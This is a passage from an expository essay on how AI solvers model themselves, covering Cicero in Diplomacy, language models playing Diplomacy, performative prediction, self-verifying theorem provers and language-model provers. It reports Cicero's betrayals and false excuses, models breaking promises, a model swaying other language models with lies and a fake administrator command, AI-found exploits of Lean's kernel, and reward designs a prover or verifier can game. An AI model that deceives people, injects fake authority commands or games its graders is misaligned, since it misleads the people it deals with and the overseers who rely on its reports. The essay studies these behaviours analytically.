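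In one test, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. In a second version, England replied that it could not trust France, and Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. In a third, England agreed but also asked France to move two armies away from the coast. Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

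The intent helps keep the language model's messages consistent with the plan. Experts judged 93 percent of messages consistent with Cicero's planned moves, compared with 83 percent when the model was given the board but no intent. Many drafts were still poor, and in live games the nonsense classifiers alone rejected about 53 percent of all drafts.

### What Cicero represents about itself

Cicero models in detail how other players see it. To predict Germany's moves, for example, it computes what Germany would expect Cicero to do, using only the board and the messages the two have exchanged. It leaves out any secret agreement with France, since Germany could not know about it.

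Two of the filters also depend on how Cicero appears to others. One estimates how likely Cicero's intended move would seem before and after a proposed message, and rejects the message if the move becomes noticeably less likely. The other, described in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), compares eight possible messages. For each, Cicero predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then calculates the value of its own intended move. The predicted play can depend on the message but not on the intended move, which the recipient doesn't know. If the values differ enough, Cicero discards the three messages with the lowest values. When experts had a preference between a kept message and a discarded one, they chose the kept one 62 percent of the time.

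Like a poker program's range, this is the fourth kind of self-model. It is hard to say how much Cicero's strength depends on it. In simulations against six programs that imitated people, removing the intents or filters did not make Cicero play worse, but those programs became friendlier the more messages they received, almost regardless of their content. Removing only the value filter in games with people would be a better test.

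Cicero has no memory of earlier games. Its language model receives the conversation, the board, recent orders, the intent, the game's settings and a rating that prompts it to imitate the top fifth of players. None of these inputs identifies the sender as a program. The model learned from people's messages, so it sometimes mentioned a personal life, earlier games or problems with the website. To reduce this, the developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

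Cicero also models only how a message will affect the current turn, not how a broken promise might damage a relationship later in the game.

Zijlstra reports that Cicero rarely announced a false plan, but often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray because the value filter rejected every honest message. On the next turn it would often apologise and say it had not seen the player's message in time, and people frequently accepted this. The language model's inputs contain no record of rejected drafts, so it could not have reported the real reason for the silence. Zijlstra suggests that it copied an excuse common in the training games.

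### Cicero's results against people

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. No player suggested in messages during the games that they thought they were playing a program, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

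The researchers had not told the players that Cicero was in their games. They expected people to treat a known program differently, and in an earlier no-press experiment some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Knowing that one player is a program can change the best move in Diplomacy because it changes what the other players do, whereas the best move in chess is the same whether or not the opponent knows what is playing.

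In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told players in advance that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games, so its advantage was clear but smaller than the win rate suggests.

Players guessed which opponents were Cicero with an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of a game. An F-score combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but if the score measures success at finding it, a player who guessed that every opponent was Cicero would also have scored about 0.8, because most of them were.

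The study also compared what players said with what they did. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

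Only about half the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, so the last column is a rough guide. People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 percent of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. They also reported lying in about 5 percent of their own messages to Cicero, compared with 2 percent of those to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. The belief was correct from one game to the next, and Cicero had no information that people held it.

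Conversation may contribute little to Cicero's victories. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so this is weak evidence about conversation with people. In the league games, the orders Cicero gave were better coordinated with other players' orders than the ones it had planned before talking, but less well coordinated than those of pairs of people.

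### General language models at Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score added years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 did best with 41.2, and the small gemma-3-12b did worst with 29.4. Stronger general models have appeared since, and none of these games included people, so the results do not show how current models would compare with Cicero.

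The software around each model keeps a private diary and a rating of every relationship, from enemy to ally, so the model has a record of its own alliances throughout the game. In one test, though, leaving out the list of earlier orders, including the model's own, increased the share of new orders that succeeded.

The four models tested for reliability broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises, according to a language model that judged their messages and orders. Promises to support another unit failed most often. Some of these failures were probably mistakes, because the models often wrote support orders that the rules did not allow.

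In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command changed the players' attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. This trick exploits the fact that the recipient is a language model. A player that knew it was one might be better prepared, but Duffy and colleagues did not test that.

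### Forecasts that change what they predict

Diplomacy belongs to a wider class of problems in which the solver's answer changes the facts that determine whether it was a good answer. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the class a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on θ, the settings of the predictor in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the predictor's loss on a data point z, the settings θ* are performatively stable when:

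θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ*)

A stable predictor is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a website forecasts how many minutes it will take to cross a bridge at rush hour. A long forecast sends some drivers elsewhere, so a forecast of f minutes leads to an actual time of 60 − 0.5f. The stable forecast is 40 minutes, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. Each week, without access to this formula, the website forecasts the time measured the week before.

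| Week | Forecast, mild reaction | Actual time | Forecast, strong reaction | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 38 | 43 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 43 | 35.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |

With the mild reaction, the forecast's distance from 40 halves every week. The forecaster reaches the stable point without representing itself, its readers or the effect of its forecasts, because the traffic it observes already includes the readers' reaction. In the last two columns, drivers react more strongly, and the actual time is 100 − 1.5f. The stable forecast is still 40, and the website starts only two minutes away from it, but each correction overshoots by more than the last.

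Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is sufficiently smooth and curved and the data do not change too much in response to the predictor. For squared error in this example, a one-minute change in the forecast must change the actual time by less than a minute. When the response is stronger, smaller corrections can help. If the website moves its forecast only 30 percent of the way from the old value to the observed time, the forecast reaches 40 minutes even with the strong reaction, and the website still needs no model of why its forecasts were wrong.

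A program could learn about its own reputation in the same way. If people lie to Cicero more than to each other, retraining on its games with them would teach it to trust promises less. It would not have to represent that people think it is a program, or that it is one. Neither Cicero nor Diplodocus learned from its matches against people in this way, and retraining would be a poor substitute for a self-model in several situations:

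- People may change how they react between rounds, as returning players do once they have learned a program's habits. The program is then always adapting to how people treated its predecessor.
- There may be several stable points. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail, while a forecast that it is safe can keep it safe. Retraining may settle on either, depending on where it starts.
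- A stable predictor need not be the best available. If crossing times vary less when the bridge is quieter, a forecast slightly above 40 would drive some cars away and could have a smaller average error. Retraining on observed times would undo that improvement. To find it, something in the system, or its designers, has to take account of how forecasts change traffic. Proposals for powerful predictors with no self-concept have to deal with this difference.
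- Some answers count only once. A player about to propose an alliance cannot send the message, observe the betrayal and try again with the same person in the same position.

Cicero's value filter handles the last case by predicting how the recipient would respond to each message before Cicero sends any. Cicero therefore needs a model of the effects of its own messages, but the calculation would be the same if a person were sending them.

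## Theorem provers that verify themselves, and proof by reflection

Unlike the game-playing programs, some theorem provers contain a description of their own code and prove theorems about it. This is the fifth of the six kinds of self-model.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of proofs written in a formal language by people and, increasingly, by language models. Well-known ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Much of their code consists of tactics, which are procedures that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. Tactics are long and complicated, so they probably contain mistakes. A small trusted part of the program, called the kernel, checks every proof and rejects the result if a tactic takes an invalid step.

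A mistake in the kernel is more serious. If it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, it is a soundness bug, and one such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Developers therefore try to keep kernels short. HOL Light's has about 400 lines, as Davis and Myreen (2015) note in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. The software that runs a kernel is usually far larger. The source code of OCaml, the language HOL Light uses, or of a Common Lisp system is 15 to 50 megabytes.

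### Proof by reflection

Checking every step can make simple facts expensive to prove. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, gives a definition of even and odd numbers that amounts to three rules:

1. 0 is even.
2. If n is odd, n + 1 is even.
3. If n is even, n + 1 is odd.

A direct proof that 1,000,000 is even uses rule 1 once and each of the other rules 500,000 times, for a total of 1,000,001 steps.

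Proof by reflection replaces these steps with a calculation. The user defines a function, isEven(n), that returns "true" if dividing n by 2 leaves no remainder. The user then proves a theorem that, for every n, if isEven(n) is true, n is even. Proving that 1,000,000 is even now takes only this theorem and the claim that isEven(1,000,000) is true, which the kernel checks by running the function. A direct proof that a trillion is even would have a trillion and one steps, while the reflective proof would be the same as for 1,000,000 except for the longer number.

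The kernel still has to do the calculation. If it stored numbers as tallies, it would count through a million marks. Lean's kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic instead, which adds to the code that users must trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) warns that bugs in older versions of GMP, an arithmetic library Lean uses, can in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results. The same release limits each number the kernel computes to 128 megabytes, because a short proof could otherwise make it construct a number that takes up many gigabytes.

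Several current tactics work by reflection. Rocq's "ring" proves equations by running a verified procedure that puts both sides into a standard form. Lean's "decide" settles a statement by running a function whose answers have been proved correct. Lean's "bv_decide" turns a statement about fixed-length binary numbers into a SAT formula, uses a SAT solver to produce a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and checks that proof with a verified checker. Carneiro reported in 2024 that proofs by reflection were comparatively rare in Lean, partly because its kernel was not very efficient at running functions. Lean's developers have since redefined "and", "or" and "not" so that the kernel can evaluate them faster.

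The theorem about isEven describes code that the kernel will run, but that code is only one small function that the user supplied. Milawa applies the same method to its own proof checker.

### Milawa's eleven checkers

Jared Davis built Milawa as a doctoral student at the University of Texas. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp code. About half define the Level 1 checker, which accepts only the most basic steps of Milawa's logic. Even the step from "p or q" to "q or p" takes a short derivation:

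1. p or q (given)
2. not p, or p (basic rule)
3. q or p (from lines 1 and 2, by a rule called cut)

The Level 2 checker accepts this as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Before the kernel will switch to a new checker, the user must prove that the shortcuts are safe. Davis and Myreen call the required statement the fidelity claim:

If the new checker accepts x, there is a proof p that Level 1 accepts and that has the same conclusion as x.

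To prove this, the developers wrote a function for each shortcut that expands it into Level 1 steps. They then proved that the function always produces a well-formed proof that has the right conclusion and is accepted by Level 1. Once the kernel has checked the fidelity claim, it no longer needs the expanded proofs, because the claim guarantees that they exist.

Each new checker makes it easier to prove the fidelity claim for the next. Level 11 accepts a whole sequence of tactics as one step, so it is in effect a full theorem prover. Davis and Myreen measured the reduction in proof size for one theorem, which states that Milawa's method of evaluating expressions is correct. The sizes below are measured in the linked pairs that Lisp uses to store data.

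| Checker | Size of proof (millions of pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

Attempts to produce a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The fidelity proof for Level 2, which had to use Level 1 steps, contains 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. The proofs for all the levels together contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) reports that an earlier version took between 14 and 31 hours to check on three different computers.

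The Milawa project calls the prover "self-verifying" because its own tactics find the proofs that they are sound, but people did much of the work. Davis first planned the whole proof in ACL2, the established theorem prover that Milawa imitates, and the Milawa proof follows this plan almost lemma for lemma. The interface that produces the proofs is not trusted and even lets users skip proofs while they work, but this does no harm because the kernel checks the finished proofs separately. Davis notes that this arrangement avoids relying on a prover that merely asserts "I never lie".

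### From the logic to the machine code

The fidelity proofs show that Levels 2 to 11 are as reliable as Level 1, but not that Level 1 is reliable. Davis and Myreen dealt with this separately, using another proof assistant, HOL4. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's source code follows that logic.
- Jitawa, the software that runs the kernel, executes it correctly.

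Ordinary Lisp systems are too large to verify in this way, so Jitawa was built for the purpose. It has about 8,200 machine instructions. A full run through Milawa's levels takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system.

Together, these results show that Milawa running on Jitawa can never accept a false statement. The guarantee holds if HOL4 is sound, its model of the processor matches the real one, and a small unverified program that allocates memory and handles input and output works as intended.

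### What Gödel's theorem forbids

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system (one that never proves a contradiction) cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. The theorem does not prevent a theorem prover from verifying its own code, though it is commonly misread that way.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent a prover from proving that its own checker follows certain rules, only from proving that those rules never lead to a contradiction. That the checker follows the rules is an ordinary statement about a program, like the statement that a sorting program puts names in order. A proof of consistency from inside the system would offer little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

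Löb's theorem explains why Milawa's fidelity claim has the form it does. If a system can prove "if φ has a proof in this system, then φ", it can already prove φ. (Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's theorem.) A consistent prover therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The fidelity claim is only that whatever the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof, so it avoids this problem.

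A consistent logic can still prove false statements, such as that a proof exists when it does not, so it could approve a bad checker. Davis and Myreen's HOL4 proof rules this out for Milawa by showing that every theorem Milawa proves is true. HOL4 can prove this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's, but anyone who doubts HOL4 would need an even stronger system to verify it the same way.

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own core, leaving out the rules for adding definitions. To stay within Gödel's limit, Harrison proved in HOL Light that its logic is consistent if the axiom that an infinite set exists is removed. With an extra axiom that provides larger sets, HOL Light can also prove that its full, original logic is consistent.

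### Candle, MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. As with Milawa, the soundness proof was done in HOL4 and extends to the machine code. The proof assumes that a model of set theory exists, which HOL4 cannot prove because of Gödel's limit.

Rocq and Lean treat a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so their kernels are type checkers. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to write a verified type checker for Rocq in Rocq. It includes a proof of completeness, meaning the checker accepts every correct proof in the part of the language it covers. The soundness proof assumes that calculations in Rocq's logic always finish, and it relies on an unverified component to check recursive definitions. In 2024 the checker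 could not check Rocq's standard library because it did not support two features of the language.

Lean4Lean took the opposite approach. Mario Carneiro first wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean, then began proving it correct. In 2024 it checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official C++ kernel. It can also check its own source code. Carneiro expects that nobody will be able to prove in Lean that such a checker always finishes, because the proof would probably require mathematics about as strong as Lean itself. Lean's checking procedure would run forever on some artificial examples, so Lean4Lean limits nested calls to 1,000, which is enough to check all of Mathlib.

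While formalising the theory, Carneiro found an error in an earlier written proof that every Lean expression has essentially one type. The checker's correctness depends on that result, though Lean's consistency does not. For the version published in 2026, Carneiro had verified parts of the checker and, in doing so, found a soundness bug that has since been fixed. The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which define objects by rules for building them, as in the example of even numbers. Outside Lean, a written proof shows that an earlier version of its logic is consistent if standard set theory with certain very large sets added is consistent. According to the abstract of Carneiro's January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean*, nobody had formalised the soundness proof.

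| Project | What its developers have proved | Where they proved it | Main assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Levels 2–11 accept only what Level 1 can prove | Milawa | Level 1 is sound |
| Milawa on Jitawa | The running prover accepts only true statements | HOL4 | HOL4 and its processor model are correct |
| Harrison's HOL Light model | A simplified kernel is sound | HOL Light | An extra axiom for the full logic |
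| Candle | The running prover is sound | HOL4 | A set theory stronger than HOL4's logic |
| MetaRocq | A checker for much of Rocq is sound and complete | Rocq | Calculations always finish |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of a complete Lean checker are correct | Lean | Inductive types and some basic theory |

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check some of the information in certain complicated inductive types. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described the bug in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short example that proved "false".

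An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, so a week-old version accepted it too. Lean4Lean had the original bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. An exact description of a program reproduces the program's mistakes, which are found only if someone tries to prove that the affected part is correct.

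AI systems found other ways to fool the kernel that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used internal models to find three more, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes:

- The kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. Nanoda caught both of the false proofs that exploited this.
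- The kernel sometimes failed to recognise that an expression was malformed when checking whether it was a proposition. Nanoda made the same mistake, but Lean4Lean probably did not.
- Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory. With enough memory, a false proof could make this 32-bit counter overflow, so that Lean reused memory that was still needed. Checkers that do not run on Lean's own software were unaffected.

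All three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The last was a fault in the software that runs the kernel, so proving Lean4Lean's source code correct would not reveal it. Davis and Myreen verified Jitawa to rule out faults at this level. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

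### A complete description that identifies nobody

Milawa has the most exact self-model of any solver discussed so far. Its logic contains definitions of its checkers and tactics that match the running code function by function, whereas AlphaFold's confidence score estimates how wrong one answer may be. Lean and Rocq are less clear examples because the kernels they normally use are written in C++ and OCaml, while Lean4Lean and MetaRocq describe separate checkers. Candle is also less clear because its formal description is in HOL4, so Candle does not need to contain it.

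Milawa's description of the program contains no statement that the program is Milawa. Davis's plan in ACL2 contained nearly the same definitions and lemmas, but there they described a program other than ACL2. Moving them into Milawa made them a self-description without adding any such statement. Similarly, Lean4Lean treats its own source code as an ordinary input when checking it.

Milawa does link the description to the running program in practice. When a user defines a function, the kernel adds the definition to its logic and creates an executable Lisp function with the same name. If the user proves the fidelity claim for a new checker, the "switch" command puts the Lisp version into use. Proving a theorem about the program can therefore change how it runs. But the link is built into the kernel's code, and the logic has no theorems about which program is running, what computer it is running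 on, or how much memory it has left. If memory runs out, Jitawa stops with an error message.

Milawa can check proofs without this self-description. The Level 1 checker would work as before, although many proofs would be too large to use. Its developers could also have installed the Level 11 checker from the start and asked users to trust it. Milawa would then accept the same short proofs just as quickly, but users would have less reason to believe the results. ACL2 works largely in this way. Its developers rely mainly on testing and code review to keep it sound, and it has more features and a faster rewriting tactic than Milawa. Lean's official kernel also checked Mathlib before Lean4Lean existed, and deleting Lean4Lean would not change the kernel's answers.

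## Theorem provers built on language models

A kernel checks proofs that a person or another program has found. For decades, those programs combined formulas by fixed rules. Language models now do much of the search, and some of them can also answer questions about themselves.

### Saturation provers

Vampire, developed mainly at the University of Manchester, and E, written by Stephan Schulz, are the best-known classical provers. Both work by saturation. They add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction or nothing new follows.

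Suppose it has to prove that 3 divides 12. It starts with four clauses:

1. x does not divide y, or y does not divide z, or x divides z
2. 3 divides 6
3. 6 divides 12
4. 3 does not divide 12 (the assumption to refute)

Clause 1 holds for all numbers x, y and z. If x is 3 and y is 6, clause 2 rules out the first part of clause 1, leaving "6 does not divide z, or 3 divides z". If z is 12, clause 3 rules out the first part of this new clause, leaving "3 divides 12". This contradicts clause 4, so the proof is complete. Each step is a resolution, the operation a SAT solver uses to learn clauses, except that the prover also has to find suitable values for x, y and z.

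Most consequences are useless, and their number grows quickly. Vampire and E keep new clauses in a queue. They take one clause at a time, combine it with every clause they have already processed, and add the results to the queue. They usually alternate between taking the shortest clause and the one that has waited longest. Vampire can also measure how fast it is getting through the queue and discard clauses it is unlikely to reach before its time runs out. This method uses a record of the program's own computation, as a chess engine's time manager does.

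In 1996, William McCune's saturation prover EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Isabelle users routinely use the provers E and Vampire to fill in the smaller steps of a proof. Competition mathematics was much harder to automate. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that before 2024, even the most advanced AI systems typically solved only a small fraction of the easiest past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

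### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Each position lists the available hypotheses and the goals left to prove, and each move is a Lean tactic. Lean has no short list of legal moves, so a language model with 3 billion parameters writes candidate tactics as text. The same network estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A tree search tries the candidates in Lean, drops those that Lean rejects and explores the most promising of the rest.

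Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. If one part seems to need 4 more tactics and the other 9, AlphaProof values the position at −9, the length of the longer branch. It tends to work on the harder part first, because proving the easier part is useless if the harder part is impossible to prove.

The network learned in three stages:

1. It read about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text.
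2. It imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib.
3. It practised on about 80 million Lean statements, which a version of DeepMind's Gemini model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on the attempts that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because it was still a statement to prove or disprove.

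For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeats its practice stage on these variants and the target. The table shows how performance rises with computation, measured by time on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved (without geometry) | Undergraduate Putnam problems solved |
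|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each one it solved, far longer than contestants get.

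Like AlphaZero's value function, AlphaProof's estimate of the remaining steps reflects both the problem and the program's own way of solving it.

The "matchmaker", which assigns practice problems, contains a clearer self-model. It records AlphaProof's recent results on each problem, more often assigns problems that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and allows more computation after failures. The record is a crude estimate of the solver's own accuracy, specific to AlphaProof, since a stronger prover would find many of the same problems too easy. The matchmaker also runs while AlphaProof trains on variants of a target problem, so it is part of the running solver. Choosing problems at random and giving each the same amount of computation would show how much the record contributes.

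According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the developers of ByteDance's geometry program, Seed-Geometry, trained a model to estimate how many steps remained, then dropped it because its large errors could harm performance in an extensive search. The final program solved 43 of 50 past IMO geometry problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2.

### Revising a proof after Lean rejects it

AlphaProof checks its work with Lean after every tactic. Other provers write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and revise it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of revision in *Goedel-Prover-V2*. Their larger model, with 32 billion parameters, is a version of the general language model Qwen3 trained further to write Lean proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of revision raised its success rate on 244 high-school competition problems from 88.1 to 90.4 percent, or about six more problems.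 On 644 Putnam problems, the number solved rose from 43 to 57. Some of this gain may come from the longer text the model could write when revising. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the gain on the high-school set shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

An error message describes a draft, so it would be just as useful to another program repairing the same draft. Provers can therefore share work. *Gödel's Poetry* (Kelly Davis, 2025) describes a system that first tries to prove a theorem with Goedel-Prover-V2. If that fails, the general model GPT-5 writes an outline with gaps, and Goedel-Prover-V2 tries to fill them.

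Seed-Prover, ByteDance's main prover, also uses summaries of its earlier attempts, which are a record of its own computation. It proves lemmas first and keeps the successful ones for later. On one problem from the 2022 IMO, it found a proof with a limit of 64 to 256 drafts when it could revise them, but needed up to 8,192 when every draft started from scratch. The comparison does not separate the effect of the summaries from that of Lean's error messages.

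For its hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures and spends days trying to prove or disprove them. It then selects a few hundred of the proved statements to use in the main proof. One criterion is how often its attempts to prove a statement succeeded, because statements it rarely proved often turn out to be crucial. Seed-Prover therefore uses its failed attempts as information about the mathematics, much as a SAT solver uses its record of conflicts. With Seed-Geometry, it fully proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO.

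Its successor, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), combines three models. The first writes a proof in ordinary language, the second turns it into a Lean outline made of lemmas, and the third proves the lemmas. If the third model disproves a lemma, the second revises the outline. If it can neither prove nor disprove one, the system breaks that lemma down in the same way. The third model alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, or 54 percent. The full system solved 88 percent but used more computation. It solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

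Language models can also prove theorems by reasoning in ordinary language, without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with written proofs that human judges marked. *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on another gold-medal-level prover, reports that OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, while DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think that it had tuned for mathematics. Without Lean, such a model has no reliable signal that a proof is wrong, so its ability to judge its own work matters more.

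### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs. They first noticed that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found mistakes. Their training has three parts.

The first is a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any mistakes and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs by the same standard. If they gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

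A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing mistakes that aren't there. The second part, a meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the listed mistakes exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so part of it could come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they aren't better.

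The third part is the prover. It writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and receives the reward:

R = F · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m)

Here F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score for it, and m is the rating of the prover's written assessment. The table gives the reward when F and m are both 1, though an assessment that misses a serious mistake would probably get a lower m.

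| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, admitting it scores 0.24 more than claiming success, but a correct proof scores much more than either. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix mistakes before answering.

The formula rewards the prover for reporting the more likely verdict rather than for expressing well-calibrated doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60 percent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If m stays the same, the self-assessment part of the reward averages 0.144 for a self-score of 1, 0.12 for 0.5 and 0.096 for 0. The prover therefore gets the highest average reward by giving itself a 1, although that score would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

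### Do the self-assessments improve the proofs?

DeepSeekMath-V2 can use its assessments to revise a proof repeatedly. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, with up to eight attempts in a row and 32 independent runs per problem. The average proof improved substantially with more attempts, and the proofs the model scored highest were much better than average. Shao and colleagues write that the model uses this "self-awareness" to improve its reasoning.

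However, the verifier that graded the proofs in this test was also used to train the prover, so both could miss the same errors. The competition results are more convincing because mathematicians graded those proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

To get these results, the model first wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually found real faults in its proofs. The model used the same weights to write and check proofs, but when checking, it received each proof as ordinary input and judged it by the same standard as anyone else's.

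Performance therefore depends on checking proofs, but it is less clear that it depends on the model recognising them as its own. Shao and colleagues' main comparisons concern the meta-verifier and repeated revision, and neither isolates the self-assessment reward. Training a version on the proof score alone, by changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, would show what that reward contributes.

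A model can also write excellent proofs without being a reliable judge of proofs in general. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) cites a study in which Gemini Deep Think, despite its gold-medal performance, was only 50 percent accurate at grading IMO proofs. The study did not limit the grading to the model's own proofs, so the model may be better or worse at judging those.

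Barkallah and colleagues improved proof checking without giving the checker any information about itself. Their method rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and a language model checks each module separately. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the method found significantly more of the errors than the same model did when it read each paper as a whole, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error.

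### General models and open problems

In 2026, language models moved from competition problems to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI reports that an internal model settled a long-standing problem in combinatorial geometry, a favourite of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in the field, called the answer surprising and the solution "an outstanding achievement".

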